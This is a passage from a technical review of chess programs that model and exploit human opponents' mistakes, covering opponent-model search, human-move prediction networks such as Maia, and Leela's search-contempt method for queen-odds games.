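Differences of one or two points could be chance. At a depth of six, the model made almost no difference until the program predicted replies better or stopped taking risks. Two extra half-moves of ordinary search added 14 points, and the model added about 5 more only when the program also predicted replies almost perfectly. Van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck suggest in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* that understanding an opponent's weak spots may be enough to defeat them. The bao results suggest that a program also needs good judgement of its own, a point Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk also make in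 *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*.

Apart from the rook ending, these games didn't start from lost positions. In positions that aren't lost, a trap needs a high miss rate and errors in the model do the most harm, as the example of the even game showed. The results may therefore underrate opponent models for odds games, although the rook ending gives no firm evidence of this.

### Safeguards against a wrong model

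The strictest safeguard (fourth row of the table) is to use the model only to break ties. If the program knew the true minimax values, this rule would allow any move in a theoretically lost position, but an ordinary evaluation function seldom rates two moves exactly equal. A looser rule, used by Jansen, limits how much the program may concede. Iida and colleagues proposed choosing the move with the highest ratio of possible gain to risk, with a constant added to the risk to control how cautious the program is.

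Another method, from Carmel and Markovitch, allows for errors in the opponent's modelled evaluations by assuming that each true value could lie anywhere within a margin around the modelled one. A wider margin makes the program more cautious, and with an unlimited margin it plays like minimax. Donkers also recommended that the program's evaluation never overrate a position unless the opponent's does too, which addresses the errors behind the failure in Lines of Action. Poker researchers have since developed methods that guarantee a limit on how much a program can lose by trying to exploit its opponent.

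Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, in *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, replaced the single opponent with several possible types, each with its own evaluation function and probability. The probability of a reply is the sum of the probabilities of the types that would choose it. One of the types is the program itself, so the average always gives some weight to the reply that minimax expects. In the example where the replies to move B are worth 8 and 6, a 70 per cent chance of the first reply makes B worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Move B is still better than move A, which is worth 7, but by less than under the single model.

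In lines of action, the mixture did better than minimax in two of three tournaments. In bao, it always beat the single-opponent version once the program's own type had some weight, and was sometimes slightly better than minimax. But it needed far more computation. The probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves also weren't the ones that won the most games, possibly because most predictions don't affect the program's choice, while a few errors at critical moments can do a lot of harm. Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was less widely useful than its inventors had hoped.

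### Trappy minimax

Opponent-model search requires a model of how the opponent evaluates positions. Trappy minimax, an algorithm from 2006, gets a rougher model from the program's own search with almost no extra computation. Game programs usually search to a depth of one half-move, then two, then three, until their time runs out, and normally use only the last score. Trappy minimax also compares that score with the earlier ones to find replies that look good for the opponent at shallow depth but bad at greater depth.

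Suppose an opponent can capture a pawn. Searches two and four half-moves deep rate the capture as a gain of one pawn, but a search eight half-moves deep finds that it loses a rook. An opponent who looks only four half-moves ahead will probably take the pawn. If the expected gain is large enough, trappy minimax will choose a slightly worse move to offer this capture.

Desdemona, an Othello program, used trappy minimax against both computers and people. Against human players on Yahoo! Games, it reached a higher rating with trappy minimax than with ordinary minimax. This result is more relevant to odds games than most of the earlier tests, in which programs played other programs. Search-contempt, which Joshi developed for Leela, also uses a shallow search as the opponent model.

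### What tempts human players

Search depth only partly measures what people miss. In a 1963 game, Tigran Petrosian, who had just become world champion, was winning easily against Viktor Korchnoi. Petrosian took an undefended pawn, and Korchnoi replied with a pawn advance that decided the game. Petrosian later said he had missed the threat, possibly because it seemed so unlikely in Korchnoi's hopeless position. He added that a strong master who doesn't see such a threat at once won't see it in half an hour of analysis either.

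Smerdon presents the game as a decoy trap, in which the victim notices a minor trick, avoids it, and stops looking for the real one. This explanation is plausible, but Petrosian himself says only that the threat went unnoticed. In both accounts, the player who was winning had stopped looking for danger. A search that goes one half-move at a time doesn't have this weakness.

Counting the correct replies can be equally misleading. Vlastimil Jansa was hopelessly lost against Eduardo Iturrizaga, who was rated 200 points higher, when Jansa made a rook move after which almost any sensible reply would win. Iturrizaga chose a reply that seemed to win at once, overlooked a rook check, and lost. Jansen's second program would have rated Jansa's move as poor because so many of the replies were correct. But the trap worked because the wrong reply was attractive, perhaps more so to a grandmaster than to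 a beginner, who might not have noticed the apparent quick win.

Samuel Reshevsky fell for another shortcut in the 1942 United States Championship. He was winning a long queen ending against Carl Pilnick when he pushed a pawn, expecting Pilnick to capture it and allow a simple win in a pawn ending. Instead, Pilnick offered his queen. Reshevsky had to take it, which left Pilnick with no legal move, so the game was drawn by stalemate. Smerdon attributes such errors to impatience, one of four weaknesses in his book; the others are overconfidence, fear and an excessive need for control.

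A player can also make a trap harder to notice without changing what it wins. *Swindlers' art* (McShane, 2020) describes a blitz game in which Smerdon had lost his queen. The natural plan for his opponent, White, was a rook check followed by a queen move that threatened mate. Smerdon could have moved a rook to the g-file, which would have prepared a checkmate if White carried out the plan. Instead, he pushed the pawn on the edge of the board. The move looked pointless but prepared a different checkmate against the same plan, and White went ahead with the plan. To favor the pawn move for this reason, a program would need to estimate how likely each move is to arouse suspicion, which neither the number of correct replies nor the depth of the refutation measures.

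Smerdon chose his examples from more than 800 swindles, so they can't show how often a trap works. Players seldom send in games where the opponent found the refutation. To estimate how often players miss it, a program needs data on what players of a given strength did in similar positions, including the many times they replied correctly.

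## Predicting the moves and mistakes of human players

Records of online chess games include the correct replies that collections of swindles leave out, as well as the mistakes. Lichess publishes its rated games, with both players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. A network trained on these games can serve as an opponent model. Given a position and a rating, it estimates how likely a player of that strength is to choose each move.

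### Training a network on human moves

A network that predicts human moves can have the same design as an engine's. AlphaZero's policy learns to match the moves its own search preferred. Training the same way on people's moves instead produces a policy that imitates people. For each position, the network assigns a probability p to the move the person played, and training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log p. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent and 3.0 when p is 5 per cent.

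McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, established this method in chess with Maia. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. They left out the fastest games and any moves made after a player had less than 30 seconds left. For each band, they tested on about 500,000 positions from later games, skipping the first ten half-moves because many players know them by heart.

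The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most likely move is the one the person played. Each Maia network did best on players near its own rating band, with peak accuracy between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent. The best version of Leela reached 46 per cent, and Stockfish, limited to various search depths, scored between 33 and 41 per cent.

Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones at every search depth, and the deepest searches were the best predictors at almost every rating. This counts against trappy minimax, which uses a shallow search to stand in for a weaker player. If that were a good substitute, a shallow Stockfish should predict weak players best. A shallow search may still find some tempting captures, but weak players evidently don't choose moves the way a shallow engine does.

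Adding even ten nodes of search lowered Maia's prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search favours moves that turn out well over moves that look natural. Maia therefore predicts from its policy alone.

### What ratings, history and the clock add

Using the player's rating to choose the network raises Maia's accuracy by four or five percentage points. The 1900 network matched 46 per cent of the moves of players rated 1100, whereas the 1100 network matched 50.8 per cent of the moves of players in the 1200s. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. A program can hold a position fixed and change only the rating, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) does to study how the network represents skill. A trap-setting program could use the same procedure to identify which players are likely to make a mistake.

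*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a network that treats a game as a text in which each move is a word. Allie predicts the next move from all the moves before it, as well as how long a person will think and when they will resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest Maia, which takes as input the board, square by square, and the seven previous positions. The paper compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, excluding positions from the opening and from severe time trouble.

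| Model | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Including earlier moves in the input improves prediction, though estimates of the gain vary. In the first Maia, adding the last six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In a small version of Maia-3, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, and going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. The benefit was largest at low ratings. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the network uses the history to infer something about the player.

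*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports larger gains with a small network trained on 117 million rapid games. The network correctly predicted 47.6 per cent of players' moves from the board and ratings alone, 52.9 per cent with the last 20 moves added, and 55.2 per cent with the clock added as well. The player's move was among the network's five most likely predictions 91 per cent of the time.

Two things probably inflate Otter's 5.2-point gain from move history. Otter's test includes openings, where recent moves reveal a player's repertoire. Its board-only version is also well below Maia-2's published accuracy, so history may partly make up for weaker predictions from the board position. The published Maia-2 figure comes from a different test, so Otter's two-point lead over it doesn't come from a direct comparison.

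Dziwniel and Lu (*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, 2026) isolated the effect of time more carefully. They trained two networks of Maia-3's design on the same games, but gave only one of them the clocks, the time limit and the pace of recent moves. This information added 0.73 points overall and 2.45 points when the player had less than 5 per cent of their time left.

In a test on new blitz games that left out openings and time trouble, a larger version of their network matched 57.9 per cent of moves and Maia-3 matched 57.5 per cent. When the test included openings, time trouble and other speeds of play, the figures were 56.8 and 55.5 per cent.

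Move-prediction accuracy can't approach 100 per cent, because people don't always play the same move in the same position. For weaker players, it seems to level off at around 50 per cent. Monroe and colleagues explain that these players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so a better network has little left to learn. Larger networks help more with strong players, who are more consistent but harder to model.

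### Likeliest moves, probabilities and blunders

Suppose a network predicts three replies to a trap. It gives 55 per cent to a recapture that refutes the trap, 25 per cent to a retreat that also keeps the opponent's advantage, and 20 per cent to a capture that loses. A program that considers only the most likely move will predict that the trap fails, but the full distribution gives the trap a 20 per cent chance of working. That is above the 6.8 per cent needed in the earlier example of a nearly lost position, but below the 40 per cent needed in the even game.

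Move-matching accuracy measures only how often the network's most likely move is the one the human played. If the network gave the losing capture 2 per cent instead of 20, its accuracy would be the same, but the program would wrongly reject the trap. Adding search to Allie raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, but its performance rating against human opponents rated 2500 rose from 2136 to 2528. Without search, it made game-deciding errors that such strong players rarely make, but too few to affect its average accuracy much.

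A program that predicts the probability of each move can, in principle, also predict how likely a player is to blunder, by having an engine mark the losing replies and adding up their probabilities. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried using their move predictors to predict blunders, but networks trained specifically to recognise blunders did far better.

They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Their test contained 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The best network was right 67.7 per cent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 per cent when it was also given the ratings, clocks and engine evaluation.

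Blunders are rarer in real games, so the network's warnings would be less reliable there than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a player blunders on one move in ten and the network is right 71.7 per cent of the time about both kinds of move. In 1,000 positions it would flag about 72 of the 100 blunders, but also about 255 of the 900 other moves, so only 22 per cent of its warnings would be correct. That is still about twice the ordinary blunder rate, and enough to justify many gambles in a lost position.

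A program that sets traps needs to predict both how likely the opponent is to blunder and which move they will play. A blunder predictor estimates only the first, but the value of a trap also depends on which mistake the opponent makes.

### Why networks underpredict blunders

Tarun Kumar S found that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. It tends to choose a sensible move even where the player made a serious error. Tarun Kumar S attributes this to training on ordinary games, where blunders are rare and so have little influence on the total penalty, and considers the problem common to all earlier models of human chess.

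Part of the problem comes from looking only at the most likely move. If 20 per cent of players make the same blunder in each of ten positions, a network that has learned this perfectly will still never choose the blunder as its top move, although ten players, each facing one of them, would make about two blunders. Real mistakes are often even harder to predict, because a position may have one natural good move and several bad ones, with the errors spread among them.

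A program can avoid this by sampling, or drawing moves at random according to the network's probabilities. The average training penalty is lowest when those probabilities match how often players choose each move, sensible or not. If 20 per cent of players blunder, the average penalty is 0.50 when the network gives the blunder a probability of 20 per cent, and 0.64 when it gives only 5 per cent.

But the network learns from billions of mostly ordinary positions, and it averages over circumstances that its inputs don't distinguish. If the inputs don't include the clock, the network makes the same prediction whether the player has two minutes left or five seconds.

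Dziwniel and Lu measured the effect of this averaging in positions where players had less than 5 per cent of their time left. People blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves in these positions. Moves sampled from the network with a clock input were blunders 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the network without one. When the researchers changed the clock input to show plenty of time in the same positions, the blunder rate fell from 11.4 to 9.0 per cent.

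With ample time left, the network without a clock played slightly worse than people do, so models do not always underpredict blunders, at least in total number. The Maia networks are especially likely to miss blunders in time trouble because their training data excludes moves made in those situations.

The network could predict the correct total number of blunders but in the wrong positions. It could underestimate the chance of a blunder when there is a subtle trap and overestimate it when there is an obvious recapture, and the two errors would cancel out. To check this, researchers would need to group positions by the predicted chance of a blunder and compare it with how often people blundered in each group.

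### How far the position predicts the mistake

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* compares the difficulty of the position, the player's skill and the time left as possible predictors of a mistake. The data cover 24.6 million moves by online amateurs, mostly in very fast games, and 880,000 by leading tournament players, all in solved endings of up to six pieces. The study leaves out positions that are already lost for the player to move. This suits odds games, where the mistakes that matter are those of the player who is winning.

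Its main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that worsen the minimax value. If a position has 20 legal moves and 18 of them are blunders, its blunder potential β is 0.9. The observed rate of blunders roughly follows the formula

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c says how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is a simple version of what economists call quantal response, in which people choose worse options less often, but still sometimes choose them. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these rates:

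| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

A strong player in a dangerous position may err more often than a weak player in a safe one. In the records, players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points.

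The researchers then trained a program to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders. It was 73 per cent accurate using blunder potential alone and 75 per cent accurate using a fuller set of difficulty measures. Accuracy was only 55 per cent using the two players' ratings and 53 per cent using the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures did not improve accuracy.

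Skill still matters, since a small difference on each move adds up over a game. When the researchers held the position fixed, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy. In most positions stronger players made fewer mistakes, but in a few common ones they made more. A program therefore can't assume that every trap is less likely to work against a higher-rated player.

People can also foresee mistakes, though less well than the program. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which the player had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the program, which had the advantage of perfect information about every legal move.

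No such information exists for a full board, but the danger of a position can still be partly predicted. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that recurred more than ten times in their data and predicted whether over a tenth of the players who reached them had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9 per cent of the time in a balanced test. Predicting a group is easier than predicting one person because individual variation averages out. But almost all these positions came from the early or late parts of games, so the result is weak evidence about middlegames, which are important for how odds bots play.

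This is good evidence that the board position helps to predict mistakes, but blunder potential is a crude guide to setting traps. Like Jansen's second program, it counts the bad moves but does not measure how attractive they are. A network's distribution can, in principle, give one tempting but losing reply a higher probability than all the winning ones.

### Predicting one opponent

A network trained on thousands of players models a population. If it gives a losing reply a probability of 20 per cent, every player might fall for the trap one time in five, or one player in five might always fall for it. The difference doesn't matter for a single trap against a stranger, but it matters a great deal against a familiar opponent. Always choosing the network's most likely move is like taking a vote among the players, which removes most of their individual mistakes.

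In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues retrained Maia separately on the games of each of 400 players. This improved accuracy at predicting their moves by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, but it required a great many games. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.8 to 58.0 per cent. With 5,000 games it rose from 53.2 to 55.0 per cent, and with 1,000 it fell from 52.7 to 49.7 per cent.

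The individual networks could also identify which of the 400 players had played a set of 100 games, with 98 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher when they used only the blunders from those games. Players therefore seem to make distinctive mistakes, which is encouraging for programs designed to exploit them.

Later methods need less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individual players. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that this method needs about 20 games because it starts from the models of other players. Carlson's program describes each player with 32 numbers and begins to benefit from them after about 60 moves, or roughly two games.

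However, knowing the player reduced the average penalty by only 0.4 per cent for players rated above 2500 and 1.1 per cent for club players. Maia-3, on which the program is built, already takes recent moves as input, and these may provide some of the same information. A short description also can't hold as much information as a network retrained on thousands of games.

For the strongest players, taking calculation into account helped much more. Carlson gave the program Stockfish's scores for the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely. Among players rated above 3000 on Lichess, these scores and the description of the player together raised accuracy from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent. The scores helped most where Maia-3's top move had a tactical refutation and the player had avoided that move.

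For these players, Maia-3's fault is roughly the opposite of Otter's, because it predicts some mistakes that they avoid by calculating. A bot that relied on its predictions against a grandmaster would probably set too many traps.

### Odds positions, slow games and tired players

An odds game begins in a position that ordinary games never reach, with the strong player missing a queen but every other piece in place. The individual networks predicted moves less accurately in positions they hadn't seen in training, although those positions still came from normal games. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a separate model for each skill group to predict a move from the preceding ones. Its accuracy was lowest after about 50 half-moves, when players have many plans to choose from.

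Allie has a more basic difficulty with odds games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* points out that Allie needs every move since the normal starting position, and an odds game has no such record. Maia-2 reads a single position, and Maia-3 fills in missing history by repeating the earliest position it has. Both can therefore accept an odds position, but their predictions may not be accurate there.

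The ratings are also unusual. Lichess pairs players of similar strength, and only 24,227 of Otter's 117 million training games, about one in 4,800, matched a player below 1100 with one rated 2000 or more. A network that takes both ratings as inputs will therefore have been trained on few examples of how people play against a far stronger opponent, and even fewer in which that opponent has given up a queen. titotal's habit of exchanging pieces at every opportunity, for example, is much more natural in an odds game than in an even one.

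The difficulty of choosing the right move may also differ in odds games. Park cites research in which expert players found this hardest in nearly equal positions, and the player who receives odds starts far ahead. Records of real odds games would be the obvious remedy, but there are not enough of them.

Slower play is also harder to model from data, Zhang and colleagues note, because most online games are fast. This matters for events such as the Jerusalem tournament, where Leela's opponents had much more time to look for refutations. Players at a board may also behave differently from the online players in the data.

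The clock is now a standard input, unlike tiredness. Otter's paper lists fatigue among the influences on human play, yet the network receives only the board, recent moves, ratings, time limit and clocks, so it can detect a tired player only through the moves they have already made. Dziwniel and Lu's network also receives how long the last eight half-moves took, but a long pause could mean tiredness, a difficult position or a careful search for the trap.

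## How Leela's search was changed to expect human errors

Predicting human mistakes helps an engine only if its search uses the prediction when comparing moves. Leela's developers made this possible in two steps. In 2023 they adjusted how Leela scores the positions at the end of each line it examines, and in 2025 they changed how the search chooses the opponent's replies within those lines.

### The contempt setting

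Since 2019, Leela's network has separately estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in games between two equally strong engines. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* presented a contempt setting in July 2023 that converts these into estimates for players of other strengths. The user enters a rating, which determines how accurately the two sides are assumed to play, and the Elo gap between them. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler likens this to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings with the best winning chances.

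The conversion can change which of two positions Leela rates higher. The table gives illustrative figures for a quiet position and a complicated one, both worth half a point between equal players.

| Position | Win / draw / loss between equals | Expected score | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 / 90 / 5% | 0.50 | 6 / 90 / 4% | 0.51 |
| Complicated | 35 / 30 / 35% | 0.50 | 55 / 26 / 19% | 0.68 |

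Against a weaker player, a complicated position is clearly better. A side that has given odds needs to prefer such positions because doing so keeps pieces on the board. When the developers tried larger handicaps, the best contempt settings were close to those for knight odds. They concluded that, whatever the handicap, the setting mainly served to produce reasonable openings and avoid forced exchanges.

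The first public bot with this setting gave knight odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), the bot used assumed ratings of 3300 for itself and 2800 for its opponent. In a game without odds, a player rated 500 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 95 per cent.

Contempt leaves the policy unchanged, so it has little effect in a short search. In the selection formula from the first section, a move with no visits gets a bonus of c · P · √N. If c is 2 and the policy gives the move a probability of 1 per cent, the bonus is 0.2 after 100 visits to the position and 2 after 10,000. A small difference in value can outweigh a bonus of 0.2, but a bonus of 2 is as large as the whole range of values. A short search may therefore never examine a good odds move that an ordinary engine would reject, even if contempt would favour the resulting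 position. The Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes. The knight-odds bot searched about 25,000 nodes a second, so it reached 10,000 in less than half a second.

Contempt also leaves the opponent's replies in the search unchanged. It only adjusts the score of the position at the end of a line. That score can account for mistakes the opponent may make later, but the search still uses strong replies within the line, so it can still find a refutation of a trap five moves deep.

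This assumption was less of a problem at knight odds than at queen odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early bots' performance in rapid games at about 2800 on Lichess's scale with knight odds and 1800 with queen odds. An evenly matched opponent at knight odds was therefore strong enough to find many refutations, while one at queen odds would miss far more.

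The network's estimates were probably a bigger problem. Contempt can only adjust the network's predictions. Without a queen, almost all of them are close to a certain loss, so rescaling them enlarges the network's errors along with the tiny real differences between moves. Contempt also can't remove the imaginary bishops that appeared in early tests. At knight odds, the position is closer to ordinary chess and the estimates can vary more.

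The decline was uneven. In 2023 the developers still got reasonable play at handicaps as large as a rook and a knight, as long as both bishops were present. They also found one network that played well at several intermediate handicaps.

### Why a longer search made play worse

In 2024 the developers introduced odds networks, which they trained on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). With these networks, Leela allowed for some human mistakes and needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves, but its search method had not changed.

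With this combination, the bots played better as they searched more nodes, up to a point, and then worse. Joshi reports that the developers therefore limited the search to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. At the speed of the first knight-odds bot, 800 nodes take about 0.03 seconds.

The first few hundred nodes help because the network alone overlooks tactics, including those available to its own side. As the search continues, more of the visits at the opponent's turns go to the strongest replies. This lowers a trap's average value towards its value when refuted, until the search prefers the move an ordinary engine would play. In *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, Kaufman (2025) blames the worse results of longer searches on "seeing too many potential good moves for the odds-receiver".

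The node limits are higher at smaller handicaps, which fits this explanation. An evenly matched opponent at knight odds is about grandmaster strength and will find more of the refutations that a long search finds. But limiting the total number of nodes weakens the search for both sides' moves, so at queen odds Leela had to give up most of its own calculation to avoid overestimating its opponent's.

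### Search-contempt step by step

Search-contempt limits only the opponent's side of the search. Despite its name, it doesn't rescale the chances of a win, draw or loss. The bots began using it in late February 2025, and Joshi's paper followed in April. The method has one new setting, a limit L on the number of visits, and works as follows:

1. At Leela's own turns, the search always picks the move with the highest total of Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), as before.
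2. At each of the opponent's turns, it applies the same rule from the opponent's side until that position has had L visits.
3. It then stores the number of visits that each reply b has received, n_L(b).
4. On every later visit to the position, it picks a reply at random, with probability n_L(b) / L, and ignores anything it has since learned about how good the replies are.

The limit applies to each of the opponent's positions separately, so positions deep in the tree may never reach it. With an infinite limit, the method is ordinary search. Joshi calls the fourth step Thompson sampling. That name usually refers to methods whose probabilities change as results come in, but the probabilities here stay fixed.

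Suppose Leela is losing and considers setting a trap. The opponent can make a natural capture that loses to a deep combination, a retreat that keeps most of the advantage, or an unlikely-looking move that refutes the trap. The policy gives these replies probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. With L = 10, the visits at first follow the policy closely because Leela hasn't yet found the combination. The table shows roughly how 1,000 visits would then be distributed, with c = 2 as before.

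| Reply | Value for Leela | First 10 visits | 1,000 visits, ordinary search | 1,000 visits, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | +0.5 | 6 | 25 | 600 |
| Retreat | −0.8 | 3 | 120 | 300 |
| Refutation | −0.95 | 1 | 855 | 100 |

When each value is weighted by its visits, the trap is worth about −0.90 in ordinary search and −0.035 with search-contempt. If a quiet alternative is worth −0.7, ordinary search chooses the quiet move and search-contempt chooses the trap. Search-contempt is computing the sum that defines exploitative play, using the stored visits as the probabilities of the replies.

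Search-contempt also visits the position after the capture 600 times, compared with 25 in ordinary search, so if the opponent does capture, Leela will have examined the combination much more thoroughly. According to Kaufman, the bots can now search deeper because they consider fewer of the opponent's possibilities and more of their own.

The limit is a rough setting for the opponent's skill. *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, the program notes Joshi wrote under the username amjshl, describes the limit in the simplest terms as the largest number of nodes the opponent searches. A stronger opponent therefore calls for a higher limit. The notes give 28 as an example that works well at queen odds.

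Like trappy minimax and opponent-model search, this method predicts replies from how an opponent might calculate, but it doesn't adjust the stored visits to match how often people choose each reply. Since even a short search made Maia's predictions less accurate, a search of 28 nodes may well predict people worse than the policy alone. The search probably helps Leela avoid moves with simple refutations, which an imagined opponent who didn't calculate would overlook.

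Joshi also varied the limit in ordinary chess by having the engine play itself. It played 100 games at each setting, searching 1,000 nodes per move. With a limit too high to have any effect, both sides soon exchanged pieces and most games were drawn. At a limit of 8, decisive games were about as common as draws, and at a limit of 1 they were more than 2.5 times as common. At low limits the play was weaker but full of trapped pieces, sacrifices and short tactics. The network was the same throughout, so the complications came from how the search treated the opponent.

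### The queen-odds test

Joshi measured the effect in odds games by running both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives Leela's win percentages. The last column converts them into rating differences with the Elo formula, treating each percentage as a score.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt | Advantage of search-contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% | about 110 points |
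| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% | about 160 points |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% | about 450 points |

The difference at 20,000 nodes overstates the practical benefit, because the developers already knew not to run ordinary search for that long at queen odds. With each method at its best, search-contempt leads by about 370 points, but it used 25 times as many nodes. Comparing the two at 800 nodes each best isolates the effect of the new way of choosing replies, and there the advantage is about 160 points.

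Joshi estimates that the Leela bots gained about 150 rating points against people online. An earlier version of the paper, which Joshi posted with the project's files, gave a range of 100 to 200. A gain of 150 points would raise Leela's expected score in an even match from 50 to 70 per cent. Joshi doesn't explain how the estimate was made, and a comparison of results before and after the change also depends on who chose to play and how much practice they'd had.

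The test doesn't show how well the method works against other opponents. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the limit used. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers usually test changes against networks trained on human games. If the fixed opponent was such a network with little or no search, it closely resembled the opponent that search-contempt assumes, and the benefit against people could be smaller. A fixed opponent also can't learn to expect traps.

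Joshi doesn't give the number of games either, which matters most for the decline in ordinary search from 35.25 to 25.40 per cent. With 100 games at each setting, the random error in that difference would be about 6.5 points, so the decline could be partly due to chance. With 1,000 games, the error would be about 2 points. The node limits the developers had already chosen at three handicaps are separate evidence that the decline is real. The 56-point gap at 20,000 nodes is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable length.

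The published test covered only queen odds. When the bots began using search-contempt, Kaufman reported a substantial improvement against other bots at all four standard handicaps, but gave no figures.

Joshi's paper also reports a gain of 70 points in ordinary chess, from a match that search-contempt won 37 games to 17, with 46 draws. The opponent was ordinary search with extra randomness in its choice of moves, which engines use to produce varied training games. The match therefore isn't evidence that search-contempt would beat an ordinary engine at full strength.

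### Blunders caused by the limit

If a reply has no visits when the search reaches the limit, its probability in that position stays at zero. Suppose in the earlier example the capture had received seven of the first ten visits, the retreat three and the refutation none. Leela would then value the trap at +0.11, even if the refutation were checkmate.

In April 2025, a player who had faced LeelaQueenOdds many times complained that it sometimes made one-move blunders, even just after the opening, and suspected that it was sharing its hardware with too many other games. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thought the likelier cause was the limit on the opponent's nodes, which was then 40, the estimated level of a fair opponent at queen odds. Kaufman added that the bot has to assume fairly weak replies to win such games at all.

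The limit can also hide errors in Leela's own evaluation. In one of Joshi's self-play games, White could have kept the position balanced with a rook move, but search-contempt, with a limit of 5, chose a pawn push. The network rated the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly equal, but its true value was about −0.82, close to a loss. Ordinary search would have avoided the mistake by giving more visits to Black's best reply. Search-contempt modeled an opponent who evaluated the position with the same network and had only five nodes to find the error.

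Joshi sees positions like this as useful for training because they expose the network's errors. In an odds game, the same error throws away a playable position. Donkers had warned of a similar problem in opponent-model search.

In August 2025, amjshl (2025) proposed a setting that might prevent some of these blunders. It applies a temperature to the stored visit counts, and a value above 1 makes the replies more equally likely. With the usual formula, which raises each count to the power 1/T, a temperature of 2 would change shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to about 47, 33 and 19. Leela would then give the refutation more weight. Under that formula, though, a reply with no visits would still have a probability of zero, and amjshl recommended leaving the temperature at 1.

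### Changes since the first version

The developers later addressed the blunders by restoring some ordinary search. Kolby Mcgowan, who works on the bots as Lucario6607, explained the change in Kaufman's discussion thread in December 2025. The search now divides its nodes between ordinary search, which can find replies the limit would exclude, and sampling from the stored visits. The share of sampling increases as the search goes on.

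In the example with the trap, if a quarter of the 1,000 visits followed the ordinary rule and the search averaged all the visits, the trap's value would fall from −0.035 to about −0.24. Leela would still choose it over a quiet move worth −0.7. If the quiet move were worth −0.1, Leela would choose the quiet move, whereas with sampling alone it would still choose the trap. The ordinary visits therefore make Leela less likely to set a trap when the quiet alternative is better.

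Another change makes the total number of nodes depend on the position. Kaufman suggested it, and a developer known as Borg wrote the code. The Leela Chess Zero project reported in December 2025 that the bots now examine more nodes once the position is no longer objectively lost. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a trap has to work far more often in an even position than in a nearly lost one to be worth setting. Accurate calculation therefore becomes more valuable relative to gambling on a mistake once Leela has caught up. The developers hoped for a similar improvement from adjusting the search-contempt limit.

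According to Mcgowan, a long search still "eventually refutes itself and stops trying for tricks". This qualifies Joshi's conclusion that search-contempt keeps improving with more nodes. Joshi tested three node counts, up to 20,000, on a version without the added ordinary search. The ordinary visits are a likely cause, since they find the refutations and their number keeps growing in a long search even as their share falls.

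The imagined opponent's replies currently depend partly on values that Leela's search has calculated. Mcgowan proposes to remedy this by separating the opponent from Leela's search. Researchers who attacked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, used a search that avoids this dependence. In a chess version, a network that imitates people would run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns, without access to what Leela had found. This would take much more computation. At 40 nodes per search, modelling the replies in 1,000 of the opponent's positions would take 40,000 nodes.

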